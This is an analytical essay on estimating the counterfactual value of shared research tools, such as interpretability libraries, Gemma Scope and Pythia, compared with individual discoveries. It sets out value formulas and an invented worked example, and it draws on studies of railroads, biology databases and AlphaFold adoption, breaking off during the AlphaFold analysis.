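# Estimating the counterfactual value of shared research tools compared with individual discoveries

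## Research tools and discoveries in interpretability

A research tool is anything people make for others to use in research, such as code, trained weights, data, materials or a hosted service. A discovery is a finding about the world, or about an AI model, that is valuable because people know it. The counterfactual value of either is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. That difference is hard to estimate in any science, and tools add a further difficulty because most of what they make possible appears in papers by people who did not build them. The problem is acute in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model and how this produces its behaviour, because much of the work there uses a few freely released tools.

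### Looking inside a model

Developers design a language model's training procedure, but they do not write the computation that training produces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. Researchers who look inside a model find long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer produces for every token (a word or a piece of one). Each number is the output of one "neuron", which usually responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it.

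A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to break a model's activations into a few active features out of a very large set. Given a list of activations x, an encoder computes f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ sets most entries to zero, and a decoder then rebuilds x as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each entry of f is a feature, and f is often at least 32 times longer than x. Training the SAEs in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀, which is the rebuilding error plus a penalty for every non-zero entry. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run a lot of text through the model and read the passages where the feature is most active. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature that fires at the ends of plural subjects, as in "the keys". Researchers still disagree about how faithfully such features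 describe the model.

Each layer of a language model contains an attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes every token separately. A transcoder has the same two-part structure as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, again through a long and mostly empty list of features. It therefore imitates one step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE describes a state of the model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that this is useful because the direct connections between transcoder features become linear when the attention patterns are held fixed, which makes it much easier to work out how much one feature contributes to another. Features linked in this way, from the input to the model's answer, form a circuit.

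### Five kinds of shared tool

TransformerLens is a code library that lets researchers load an open model such as GPT-2, record any internal activation, and edit, remove or replace activations while the model runs. Its author wrote it out of frustration with the open tooling available outside Anthropic, and explains in the documentation, *Transformer Lens*, that the aim was to shorten the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result.

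Gemma Scope is a set of trained weights. In announcing it, Google DeepMind (2024) compared SAEs to a microscope for looking inside a language model. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features in total. They cover every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The release also includes one suite of transcoders. Few outside groups could have paid to train such a collection. A successor, released in December 2025, has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models.

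A model suite is a family of models released together for study, often in several sizes and with checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile, a public text collection, and once on the Pile without its near-duplicates. They kept the order of the data constant and saved 154 checkpoints per model. Of the other suites they compared, one offered 30 checkpoints and the rest eight or fewer. Researchers can use the checkpoints to study when a model acquires a property. For instance, Biderman and colleagues found that the larger models began to do better on tasks involving terms common in the training data only after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training.

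Neuronpedia is a hosted service where visitors can browse a model's features and search their written explanations, for example on its *Gemma-3-27B* page. Visitors can also steer a model by turning its features up or down and watching the output change. They don't need to own a powerful computer to do any of this.

An analysis pipeline joins several steps of a study into one program. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built one, circuit-tracer, during a fellowship at Anthropic, which released it to the public on 29 May 2025. The program takes a model, its transcoders and a prompt, and computes a graph of the features that led to the model's next word. The user then prunes the graph, labels the features and tests the labels by changing feature values. In one demonstration, Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma 2 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found features for Texas between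 "Dallas" and "Austin" in the graph. When they suppressed those features and amplified the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the most likely answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%.

These tools depend on one another. By default, circuit-tracer runs on TransformerLens. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) acknowledges that circuit-tracer's graphs for Gemma 2 use transcoders from Gemma Scope, and Neuronpedia hosts the interface. A paper that cites only circuit-tracer may therefore depend on three other tools. The combination is now common enough to be studied itself. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) audits feature labels and deliberately uses only released models, SAEs and labels, because practitioners use them.

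### One study from question to result

*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, by Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) at the University of New South Wales, examines how a language model answers questions whose answers change from year to year, such as "In 2024, who won the MTV Europe Music Award for Best Video?" The paper looks for the features that represent the year.

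| Step | What they did | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|
| Choose models | Took Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B | Published weights of all three |
| Write questions | Built a set of about 26,000, covering 2010 to 2025 | Wikidata and Wikipedia |
| Split activity into features | Trained nothing themselves | Released transcoders, including Gemma Scope's |
| Trace each answer | Made graphs of about 17,000 nodes per prompt | circuit-tracer |
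| Sort the features | Kept those active at the year in every graph, or in every graph for one year | None |
| Read the features | Used existing labels, and wrote a set for Llama | Neuronpedia |
| Check against events | Tried people, places and events from each year | A list written by Google's Gemini 3 |
| Suppress and amplify features | Measured how the answers changed | Three public question sets, for comparison |
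| Compare with older methods | Reran two earlier kinds of circuit analysis | Public code, which they adapted |

In Gemma 2, the sorting left 31 features that were active regardless of the year, most of them with labels such as "numbers representing years". The researchers then reversed the activations of these features and asked the questions again. The model's score on questions about 2020, which measures from 0 to 1 how well its answers matched the expected ones, fell from 0.908 to 0.381. Doing the same to 31 random features lowered it only to 0.736. This is decent evidence that the 31 features matter for dates in particular, but weaker evidence that they do nothing else, because the score also fell below the 0.514 that the model reached when the question said only "recently". Amplifying the features of a single year to try to move the model to that year worked poorly.

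All but one of the table's rows include a shared resource, but these resources are not equally important. No set of feature labels existed for Llama, so the researchers did the extra work of making one. They got no results for larger models, partly because no suitable transcoders were available and partly because they lacked computing power. Other studies depend even less on a shared tool. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) ran its main experiments on Qwen-3 models and used the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders to repeat them on Gemma 3. Without that release, the Qwen-3 result would still exist, but it would not have been checked on a second family of models.

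### A circuit as a discovery

One well-known discovery is the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2023 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to particular attention heads, which move information between tokens, and named three of them "name movers" because they seemed to copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Finding the first circuits took patient work by hand. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the routine. Researchers choose a behaviour that the model performs well, decide what counts as a component, intervene to see which components matter, guess their roles, and repeat until a small and stable set remains.

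Researchers can use the discovery of this circuit without installing anything. After reading about it, they can look for something similar in another model the same afternoon, and the finding stays useful when a software library changes. But it can turn out to be wrong or only partly right. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of the analysis by replacing each head's output with its output on an altered sentence. The three name movers had the three strongest effects in the expected direction. But when the team replaced the outputs of all three with average values, the model's preference for the right name hardly changed (from 3.484 to 3.520 on their measure), so this test did not show that the model needs them. A second group of heads, which the original study had described as guiding the name movers, had the reported effect on two of the three.

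Researchers now often make discoveries using shared tools. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used circuit-tracer and its transcoders to study the Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model has features for "accountant" that are active before it writes the article and help it choose "an" over "a". Setting those features to zero made the model worse at producing "an". Hanna and Ameisen had also both worked on circuit-tracer.

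### Where the two overlap

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) began as a finding, whereas a file containing 400 trained SAEs is a tool. The mathematics of SAEs comes from decades of earlier work on sparse coding, but the discovery that they could extract readable features from a language model was new in 2023. People could act on that discovery once they knew about it.

Transcoders also went quickly from discovery to shared tool. In June 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda reported in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that transcoders worked at least as well as SAEs on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They also used transcoders to learn something new about how GPT-2 small compares numbers. That same summer, Gemma Scope, which Nanda also co-wrote, included a suite of transcoders. Within a year circuit-tracer was loading that suite automatically, and in 2026 Govindan and colleagues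 could use transcoders without training any. Sometimes one paper contributes both a tool and a discovery. The Pythia paper released a suite of models and also reported that a passage's position in the training data does not affect whether the model memorises it.

In practice, a contribution is a discovery if other people benefit from it just by knowing it, and a tool if they have to run, load or query it. A paper that offers both needs two estimates, because one part may be much easier to replace than the other.

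### Replaceability

A contribution is replaceable if someone else would soon have supplied an adequate substitute. The time until that happens is the replacement delay. We can learn little about this delay from how heavily a contribution is used. When Hanna and colleagues began work on circuit-tracer, there was no public implementation of the method it uses, but EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, produced another at about the same time. If every user of circuit-tracer could easily have switched to EleutherAI's version, the counterfactual value of the code is small, however many papers cite it. A second program for tracing circuits does not supply the transcoders that Hanna and colleagues trained for Qwen-3, so their value has to be estimated separately.

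The counterfactual value of a discovery should be estimated in the same way. A team at Anthropic had already reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models, picks a rhyme word in advance and writes the line to fit it, so the idea that language models plan ahead predates Hanna and Ameisen's work. They added evidence from open models and the finding that this ability grows with model size. Without their work, the field would have lacked these results until someone else produced them.

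The question is whether interpretability would have lost more without the tool or without the finding. For transcoders, the two losses overlap because the tool depends on the method. If Google DeepMind had left transcoders out of Gemma Scope, the method would still have been public, and another group with enough computing power could have trained a set. But nobody could have trained any without the published method until someone else thought of it.

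## Setting out the estimate

To estimate what interpretability would have lost without Gemma Scope, we have to decide what researchers would have had instead. This alternative is the baseline. Two people who agree on every fact about a tool can still value it very differently if they choose different baselines, so it makes sense to choose one before measuring anything.

### Choosing a baseline

A toolmaker's contribution looks largest when the baseline is a world in which nobody ever makes such a tool. People adopt this baseline, often without noticing, when they count every paper that used a tool as a paper that the tool made possible. For Gemma Scope, it would mean that researchers in late 2026 still had no large collection of SAEs to download, which is hard to believe because the method was public.

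A more modest baseline is the best tool that already existed. Without Pythia, a researcher could still have used an existing suite with fewer checkpoints to study when a model acquires some property. Against this baseline, Pythia gets credit for the finer timeline and its other improvements, but not for the whole study.

If someone else would have built the same tool later, its counterfactual value depends mostly on the length of the delay. For circuit-tracer's code, which EleutherAI soon matched, the delay was close to zero.

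Each group might instead have built its own version in private. This is plausible for much of what TransformerLens does, since a competent programmer can write code to record and edit a model's activations. Most of the papers would probably still exist, but many people would have written the same code, and some groups would have given up.

*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, calls the baseline "business as usual". It says this "does not mean doing nothing", because people go on pursuing their aims by other means. Outcomes that would have happened anyway are deadweight, and only the rest count as additional. The guide also warns that overestimating the costs of business as usual will make action look too attractive, and a toolmaker applying for more funding has an obvious motive to overestimate them.

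Economic historians have argued about baselines since 1964, when Robert Fogel asked how much railroads had contributed to the American economy of 1890. Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* recounts his answer that the contribution depended on what other transport people would have had. He simulated the canals that Americans would have dug if they had not had railroads.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, repeated the exercise for agriculture, using digitised maps and the cheapest freight routes between counties. They estimated that with no railroads and nothing in their place, farmland would have lost 63.5% of its value, an annual loss equal to 3.40% of national output. Fogel's canals would have reduced that loss by only 13%, and better country roads by about 20%. A realistic baseline can also be worse than the simple one. Without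 competition from railroads, shipping companies might have raised their prices, which would have made the loss an estimated 22% larger.

In both studies, the researcher decides which canals exist. Swisher's *Reassessing Railroads and Growth* instead models a world without railroads in which profit-seeking companies choose which canals to build. An estimate for a research tool also needs to model other people's choices, because releasing the tool changes them. Once Gemma Scope was out, other groups had much less reason to train a similar set of SAEs for Gemma 2. The lack of a rival set is therefore poor evidence that nobody would have made one without Gemma Scope.

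For most tools, the realistic baseline changes over time. Until a substitute appears, researchers would make do with older tools, write their own or work on something else. After that, they would use the substitute.

### Which value?

"The value of Gemma Scope" can mean at least four things. The first is the value of its existing at all. The second is the value of its being open, which we estimate by imagining that Google DeepMind had trained the same SAEs but kept them private. The company could still have done its own studies, but outside groups would have lost access, and few of them could have paid for the training. Openness matters less to each user of a simple code library, who could more easily write their own, although the repeated work adds up when there are many users.

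The third is the value of this particular team having built it. Shapiro (2007), in *Patent Reform*, distinguishes the social value of having an invention from the contribution of any one inventor. If two firms make the same invention at the same time, society gains the whole invention, but each firm's contribution is zero because the other would have supplied it. In practice the two versions usually differ a little, and Shapiro suggests rewarding each inventor for the distinctive part. For circuit-tracer, the distinctive part would include the Qwen-3 transcoders.

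The fourth is the value of one more year of maintenance. Most published figures for research tools measure this, including UniProt's (2025) estimate that its protein database benefits users by €373–565 million a year. The European Bioinformatics Institute commissioned a larger study, Frontier Economics' *Open data* (2026), to value its 30 or so free biological databases. Frontier surveyed more than 2,500 users, who said they would pay an average of £3,352 a year to keep their access. Scaled up to all users, that is 16 times the databases' running costs, but the time users say they save is worth 108 times those costs. The gap is partly because many people named a sum they could afford rather than what the databases were worth to them.

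Neither figure measures what biology would have lost if nobody had founded the databases. Other institutions would have had decades to build substitutes in that case, but if the databases closed tomorrow, nobody would have had time to prepare.

The loss from no longer maintaining an interpretability tool depends on the kind of tool. If Neuronpedia's servers stopped, visitors would lose the service that day. Downloaded SAEs would keep working, although fewer people would want them as newer models replaced the ones they were trained on. A code library would work until a new model or a change in another library broke it.

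### The formula for a tool

The counterfactual value of a tool is roughly

value = T × n × [d(v − w) + (1 − d)c] − K

T is the replacement delay in years and n is the number of projects per year that use the tool, so T × n is the number of projects that benefit before a substitute would have arrived. The square bracket gives the average gain per project. A fraction d of the projects, the dependence share, would not have happened without the tool. Each of these is worth v, but its researchers would otherwise have done something worth w, so the gain is v − w. The other projects would have gone ahead anyway, and the tool saves each of them an amount of effort c. K is the value of the resources used to make the tool, including the research that its builders gave up. A convenient unit for all these values is the researcher-year, the worth of one year of a typical researcher's work.

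People most often forget the term w. Without transcoders, Govindan and colleagues would still have done research, perhaps on dates using the older circuit methods they reran for comparison, or perhaps on something else. The field gained only the difference in value between that work and the paper they wrote.

Some projects depend on a tool for only part of their work. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* would have reached its main result without Gemma Scope 2, but would not have included its check on a second family of models. The simplest solution is to treat that check as a separate, small project that depends on the tool.

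The extra effort of working without a tool also sets a rough ceiling on v − w. Researchers who lack the tool can do the same project the hard way or switch to a different one. If they switch, they presumably think they lose less by switching than by putting in the extra effort. So if a project that depends on a set of transcoders would have taken an extra half researcher-year without them, it has probably gained no more than half a researcher-year from the set. The ceiling doesn't hold when researchers can't get the computing power at any price, or when a result is worth far more to the field than to the person choosing the project.

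Frontier Economics made the closest real calculation to this formula when it estimated the returns on research that the databases enable. Its two parts correspond to the two halves of the square bracket. For dependent work, the consultants took the time that users spend with the databases, worth £5.8 billion a year, and multiplied it by 67%, the share of respondents who could neither obtain an equivalent nor re-create one. They then added the time saved, 11 hours per user per week, worth £11.8 billion a year. Finally, they multiplied the sum by 40%, a typical social return on research spending, to get £6.3 billion a year.

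This is probably too high as an estimate of d(v − w) + (1 − d)c. It leaves out w, the work that biologists would have done without the databases. It also includes saved time for all users, including the 67% whose work it has already counted as impossible without the databases. If we count saved time only for the remaining third, and assume that everyone saves the same amount, the result falls to about £3.1 billion.

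The survey also shows how hard it is to estimate c. Respondents typically needed 5 minutes to get the data they used most. Those who thought they could find an equivalent elsewhere expected this to take 8 hours, and those who thought they could re-create the data expected that to take 150 hours. The database saves a day's work if a user has to find an equivalent only once, but about 1,600 hours a year if the user has to search again at each of the 199 visits that a typical user makes, which is roughly all the time that respondents spend on research. When the consultants asked people how they had estimated their time savings, 27% of those who replied said that they could not estimate them or would not answer. Excluding these answers and the admitted guesses made little difference to the average, but the remaining respondents were no better placed to know how long their work would take without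 the databases.

### The formula for a discovery

For a discovery, the estimate is shorter:

value = T × f − K

Here f is the yearly benefit of knowing the finding, and T and K are as before. The formula looks simpler mainly because f combines benefits that are hard to estimate separately. Someone who reads about latent planning in Qwen-3 and cancels a month of experiments has saved effort, just as a tool's user does. Someone who starts a new project because of the paper has gained v − w. We could in principle split f into the same pieces as for a tool, but nobody has to download or install a finding, so there is no list of the people who used it.

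The value of f may be negative for a while if the finding is wrong and others build on it before anyone notices. For a discovery that leads to tools, as transcoders did, f includes some of the work people do with those tools, so adding the value of the discovery to the value of the tools would count that work twice.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose that 50 projects a year use a tool that took 3 researcher-years to make, and that 20% of them depend on it. A dependent project is worth half a researcher-year more than its alternative, and the tool saves every other project a tenth of a researcher-year. The average gain per project is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 researcher-years, so the 50 projects gain 9 researcher-years for each year the tool would otherwise have been delayed. For comparison, suppose that a discovery took 1 researcher-year to make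 and is worth 6 researcher-years per year.

| Replacement delay | Net value of the tool | Net value of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| 8 months | 3 | 3 |
| 1 year | 6 | 5 |
| 2 years | 15 | 11 |

The tool is worth slightly more than the discovery if the delay is one year. If the delay is three months, the tool has a negative value even though people use it just as much, because its builders would have done more good by continuing their own research and waiting for someone else's version. The tool's value becomes positive when the delay exceeds four months, and the discovery's when it exceeds two.

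The two delays may differ. If other people would have taken a year to make the discovery, the tool is equally valuable if they would have taken a little under 11 months to produce it. So a comparison between tools and discoveries can depend on small differences in how soon someone else would have produced each.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the tool's net value of 6 at a delay of one year, and changes one input at a time.

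| Input | Net value if halved | Net value if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement delay, T | 1.5 | 15 |
| Projects per year, n | 1.5 | 15 |
| Gain per dependent project, v − w | 3.5 | 11 |
| Dependence share, d | 4 | 10 |
| Effort saved on other projects, c | 4 | 10 |
| Cost, K | 7.5 | 3 |

T and n matter most because they multiply everything else except the cost. We can estimate n from citations, downloads and published code, but T is harder to observe because once a tool exists, the substitute may never appear. An evaluator with a month should therefore spend most of it estimating T, for instance by finding out who else was working on something similar.

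The dependence share, d, matters less than one might expect. Its effect depends on the gap between v − w and c, which is 0.4 in this example. If a dependent project gained only 0.1 over its alternative, the same as the effort saved on every other project, d would make no difference. Asking users whether they "could have done it without the tool" is therefore of little use unless we also ask what they would have done instead.

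Using the most likely delay instead of the average one is also a mistake. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone else would have built the tool in three months and a 10% chance that it would have taken ten years. The average delay is then about 1.2 years. If use stayed constant, the tool's expected value would be about five times its value under the most likely delay. A tool can therefore be well worth building even if someone else would probably have built it soon.

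80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, came to a related view about jobs. It had argued early on that a surgeon who saves 100 lives has less impact than this number suggests, because someone else would have taken the post. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains that the organisation now gives this argument less weight, partly because a skilled job that somebody turns down often stays empty for lack of a suitable substitute.

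### What the formulas leave out

The formulas treat replacement as a single event, after which the original adds nothing, but real substitutes are usually imperfect. If somebody releases a tool after three months that provides 80% of the benefit, and a full equivalent takes two years, the original adds its full benefit for three months and a fifth of it for the next 21. This raises its net value in the worked example from −0.75 to 2.4.

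The worth of a project, v, is uncertain too, and a few projects may account for most of the total. In the example, ten projects a year depend on the tool. If nine of them gained nothing over their alternatives and the tenth gained 10 researcher-years, the tool's net value would be 11. A survey of typical users could easily miss the tenth project.

Lacking a tool only postpones some projects. A researcher who cannot get transcoders this year may do the same study next year, when a substitute is available. The field then loses a year's use of the result, which is usually worth much less than v − w. Counting such a project as fully dependent on the tool overstates the tool's value.

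Other omissions make a tool look less valuable than it is. If its release saves another team from building the same thing, that team can do other research, and the formula has no term for this. The saving is small when the other team has nearly finished.

Benefits may also outlast T. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* distinguishes between speeding up progress temporarily and permanently. If a tool arrives a year early but the field later ends up where it would have been anyway, the gain stops. If everything afterwards also happens a year sooner, the gain continues, and the formula captures only the part that falls within T. Frontier Economics assumes that knowledge from database-enabled research stays useful for 20 to 30 years, which turns a return of £6.3 billion a year into a present value of £14–44 billion. That multiplication is reasonable for research that nobody would otherwise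 have done, but if the research would have happened a year later, most of those future benefits would have come anyway.

### Total impact and counterfactual value

The total impact of a contribution is everything that followed from it, regardless of who else might have made it. Suppose that people would use the hypothetical tool for five years and the hypothetical discovery for twenty. Compared with a world where nobody ever supplied either, the tool is worth 42 researcher-years and the discovery 119. If someone else would have supplied each of them one year later, their counterfactual values are 6 and 5 researcher-years. The discovery has nearly three times the tool's total impact but slightly less counterfactual value.

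*Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, an essay from a forum on the study of progress, uses the discovery of oxygen to illustrate the difference. Carl Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley did so independently in 1774. The discovery had an enormous impact, but the world would have lost little without Scheele. The essay contrasts him with Richard Montague, who brought tools from logic into the study of meaning in language. Few people in that field would have thought to use them, so without Montague it might have been a long time before anyone did similar work.

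Counterfactual value is a better guide than total impact for someone deciding what to do next. 80,000 Hours argues in *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* that people should look for neglected work, because in a crowded area someone else would probably have done the same thing soon afterwards. Rewarding total impact can also cause waste. Shapiro explains that when the first firm to make an invention receives the invention's whole social value, too many firms compete to make it, and the duplicated effort uses up the benefit.

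One reader of the essay about oxygen replied that total impact is usually more relevant, and that the lesson about neglected areas does not require a new definition of value. Another objected to calling the second team's effort wasted. A team that has worked something out for itself understands it well and can build on it at once, so two such teams may get further than one. This seems right, although it is a stronger argument for a second team than for a tenth.

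Funders can also use total impact, but not counterfactual value, to judge whether a whole line of work deserves support. Suppose one funder had paid for both circuit-tracer and EleutherAI's version and assessed the counterfactual value of each separately. Each would have looked almost worthless because the other existed. If the funder had cancelled both for that reason, researchers would have had no public code for tracing circuits.

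## From counting users to measuring effects: the case of AlphaFold

The formula for a tool's value includes n, the number of projects per year that use it. Citations, downloads and similar records are easy to collect, so evaluators often start with them and sometimes use nothing else. These records miscount use, and even a perfect count would not show what users would have done without the tool. Researchers have gone furthest beyond counting users in their studies of AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. They have measured how much its users produce, whether the whole field produces more, and which proteins biologists now study. Their results seem to conflict, mainly because they made different comparisons.

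### How the usual counts go wrong

Citations miss everyone who uses a tool without citing it. Howison and Bullard (2016) measured how often this happens by reading 90 biology articles. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) collects their figures and those of several later studies. Only 65% of the articles mentioned any software. Of the 286 mentions, 39% cited a publication, 19% named the program the way authors name laboratory equipment, and 43% were wholly informal. The habit had not improved by 2024, when Druskat and colleagues found that more than half of all mentions gave only a name.

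Authors who do cite software often cite different things. Schindler and colleagues found in 2023 that 22% of formal software citations pointed to the program itself, while 70% pointed to an article about it. For the statistics package lme4, authors have cited more than ten items in over a hundred inconsistent forms, so counting citations to just one item finds about half of the total. People also cite tools they have not used, for instance to describe earlier work or explain why they chose something else.

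Download counts mostly reflect automated activity. A software project that tests its code after every change may install the same library dozens of times a day, and a group that runs experiments on many rented computers may download the same weights to each one. But a whole department can share a single copy. Some people also download a tool without choosing it, since installing circuit-tracer normally installs TransformerLens too. Neuronpedia requires no download, so its use would show up in visits, which include automated crawlers and people who look at one feature and leave.

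A code dependency is a record that one program needs another to run. It is better evidence of use than a download because somebody wrote code that relies on the tool. But a student's abandoned exercise counts as much as a major project, and counts of public dependencies miss unpublished code.

Searching papers for a tool's name finds informal mentions but also many false matches. In the samples that Druskat and colleagues checked by hand, between 23% and 46% of the supposed software mentions did not refer to software. The Pythia model suite shares its name with a program that particle physicists have used for decades, so a search for the name alone would greatly overcount mentions of the model suite.

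### Joining papers to code

Mockus tried to solve these problems by connecting the records. He linked a near-complete copy of the world's public code to two large databases of papers. He used the resulting network of 71 million links to study 18,247 scientific code projects. Different measures of importance agreed poorly. The rank correlation between a project's number of dependents and its number of stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) was 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A cryptography library called CIRCL had 150 stars and 9,459 dependents, while TensorFlow.js, a machine-learning library, had 25,422 stars and 790 dependents.

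Dependents and citations agreed even less, with a correlation of 0.05 among the 137 projects named by a paper in the network and 0.13 among 1,067 projects that listed a publication of their own. These figures don't show which measure is closer to scientific use. The dependents include all kinds of public software, much of it unrelated to research.

Mockus also tested the network against papers that people had annotated by hand. The annotators had found at least one open-source tool in 65 of the papers the network covered, but the network linked none of those 65 to the right code. The annotators had found the tools mostly in methods sections, whereas the network's links came from abstracts, web pages and reference lists.

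This result suggests that an evaluator should read a sample of papers before trusting any automatic count. If C papers a year cite a tool, a fraction u of them actually used it, and a fraction r of all users cite it, then

n ≈ C × u ÷ r

To estimate u, the evaluator can read a random sample of the papers that cite the tool. Estimating r requires a random sample from the whole field, including published code, because users who don't cite the tool are hard to find. Suppose that 200 papers a year cite an interpretability library, that 70% of them used it (u = 0.7), and that half of all users cite it (r = 0.5). The estimate is then 280 projects a year. If only a quarter of users cite it, the estimate doubles.

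### How many papers used AlphaFold 2?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Knowing the shape helps biologists work out what the protein does and which drugs might bind to it. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, which biologists can read cheaply from DNA. Google DeepMind released the code in July 2021 with predictions for about 365,000 proteins, and within a year it had added predictions for nearly every known protein, more than 200 million in all.

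*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) explains why AlphaFold is an unusually good case to study. The system's accuracy surprised biologists, so few could have planned around it, and they gained access almost overnight. They also keep good records, because journals require anyone who publishes an experimental structure to deposit it in the public Protein Data Bank.

In *AI in Science*, a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) link 550,000 publications to AlphaFold 2, the largest published count. They estimate that 218,000 of these publications use elements of it in their methods. Google DeepMind supported the work, but the Innovation Growth Lab says in *Impacts of AI in Science* that it kept full control of the methods, the analysis and the report.

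Both figures include indirect links, in which one paper cites another that cites AlphaFold. The detailed results list about 41,000 direct links and 640,000 indirect ones, which does not match the summary's total of 550,000. About 68% of the directly linked papers, or roughly 28,000 in less than four years, cite AlphaFold for their methods. This 28,000 is a much better starting point for n than 550,000, although it leaves out anyone who used a prediction without citing it.

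How widespread this use looks depends on what we measure. Hill and Stein found that about 2% of all protein papers in 2024 cited AlphaFold. But Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that 20.5% of the experimental structures biologists deposited that year came from papers citing it.

### Researchers who adopted it

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also asked whether researchers became more productive after they started building on AlphaFold. They compared these researchers with others in structural biology who had similar earlier records, and adjusted for fixed differences between people. Those who built on AlphaFold submitted experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate. Their total publications rose much less, by 2.5% for individual researchers and about 5% for laboratories.

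Productive researchers may be more likely to adopt new tools, and Hill and Stein cite a study by Zhengyi Yu that found this among structural biologists. Matching adopters with non-adopters on past records helps only if those records predict future output equally well for both groups. Suppose that a laboratory wins a large grant in 2022, hires three people and starts using AlphaFold. It will deposit more structures than a laboratory with the same record up to 2021 and no grant, even if AlphaFold contributes nothing.

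The study identifies users by citations, which may make this worse because researchers who try AlphaFold, get nowhere and publish nothing don't count as users.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson partly address the problem by making the same comparison for researchers who build on other recent advances in the field. If adopters were just more energetic people, those who adopted other new methods should look more productive too. They do, but the rise in structures was larger for AlphaFold adopters. This is some evidence of a real effect, though people who were about to determine many structures may have had a special reason to choose AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say that they cannot establish strict causal links.

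### The field as a whole

Counting everyone's output avoids the problem of who adopts a tool. After removing near-duplicates, Covid-19 proteins and structures of other molecules, Hill and Stein counted 61,638 experimental structures that biologists deposited between 2017 and early 2024. The number per quarter hardly changed after AlphaFold's release. More than 60% of the structures from the end of the period used data collected since the release, so biologists were not just finishing old projects.

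The flat total may be consistent with the rise of 45% to 49% among adopters. If AlphaFold raised adopters' output by 47%, and they produced the 20.5% of structures in 2024 that came from papers citing it, then without AlphaFold they would have produced about 14 structures for every 20.5 they deposited. The field's total would have been only 6% or 7% lower, a difference that would be hard to notice when the series can be compared only with its own past. The difference would be somewhat larger if adopters also wrote papers that did not cite AlphaFold. So the flat total is strong evidence against a large increase across the field, but it is little help in determining whether adopters' output rose by 47% or not at all.

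A flat total is also a poor measure of effort. Biologists determine most structures by X-ray crystallography, in which they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the shape. The last step is much easier if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold's release, researchers used this shortcut slightly less than half the time for proteins with no similar solved structure. Afterwards, the share rose by 21 percentage points, because they could start from a predicted shape instead.

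Researchers usually record their starting model when they deposit a structure, and this record is better evidence of use than a citation. By early 2024, more than half of the recorded starting models for structures without a close relative came from AlphaFold, compared with 10% for other structures. AlphaFold was therefore saving researchers work, even though they were not depositing noticeably more structures. They still had to grow the crystals, and they may have spent the saved time on more difficult proteins.

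The total may also combine two opposite effects. Some biologists no longer need an experiment because the prediction is good enough, while others attempt experiments that would previously have been too difficult. Biologists still have good reasons to do experiments. Hill and Stein cite a comparison that found that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. AlphaFold also usually shows a protein in its default shape, whereas a biologist may want to see the protein bound to a drug. Experiments may also continue because experts with secure jobs prefer to keep doing what they are good at.

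### Comparing proteins instead of people

Hill and Stein's other main analysis compares proteins whose structures biologists had already determined, about 8% of the 546,646 in the sample, with the other 92%, which we can call unsolved. AlphaFold's predictions added little information about the first group and much more about the unsolved proteins. Its release is therefore a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes access for some cases and not for similar ones. Hill and Stein analysed it by difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. They counted papers about each protein, excluding those that reported its structure.

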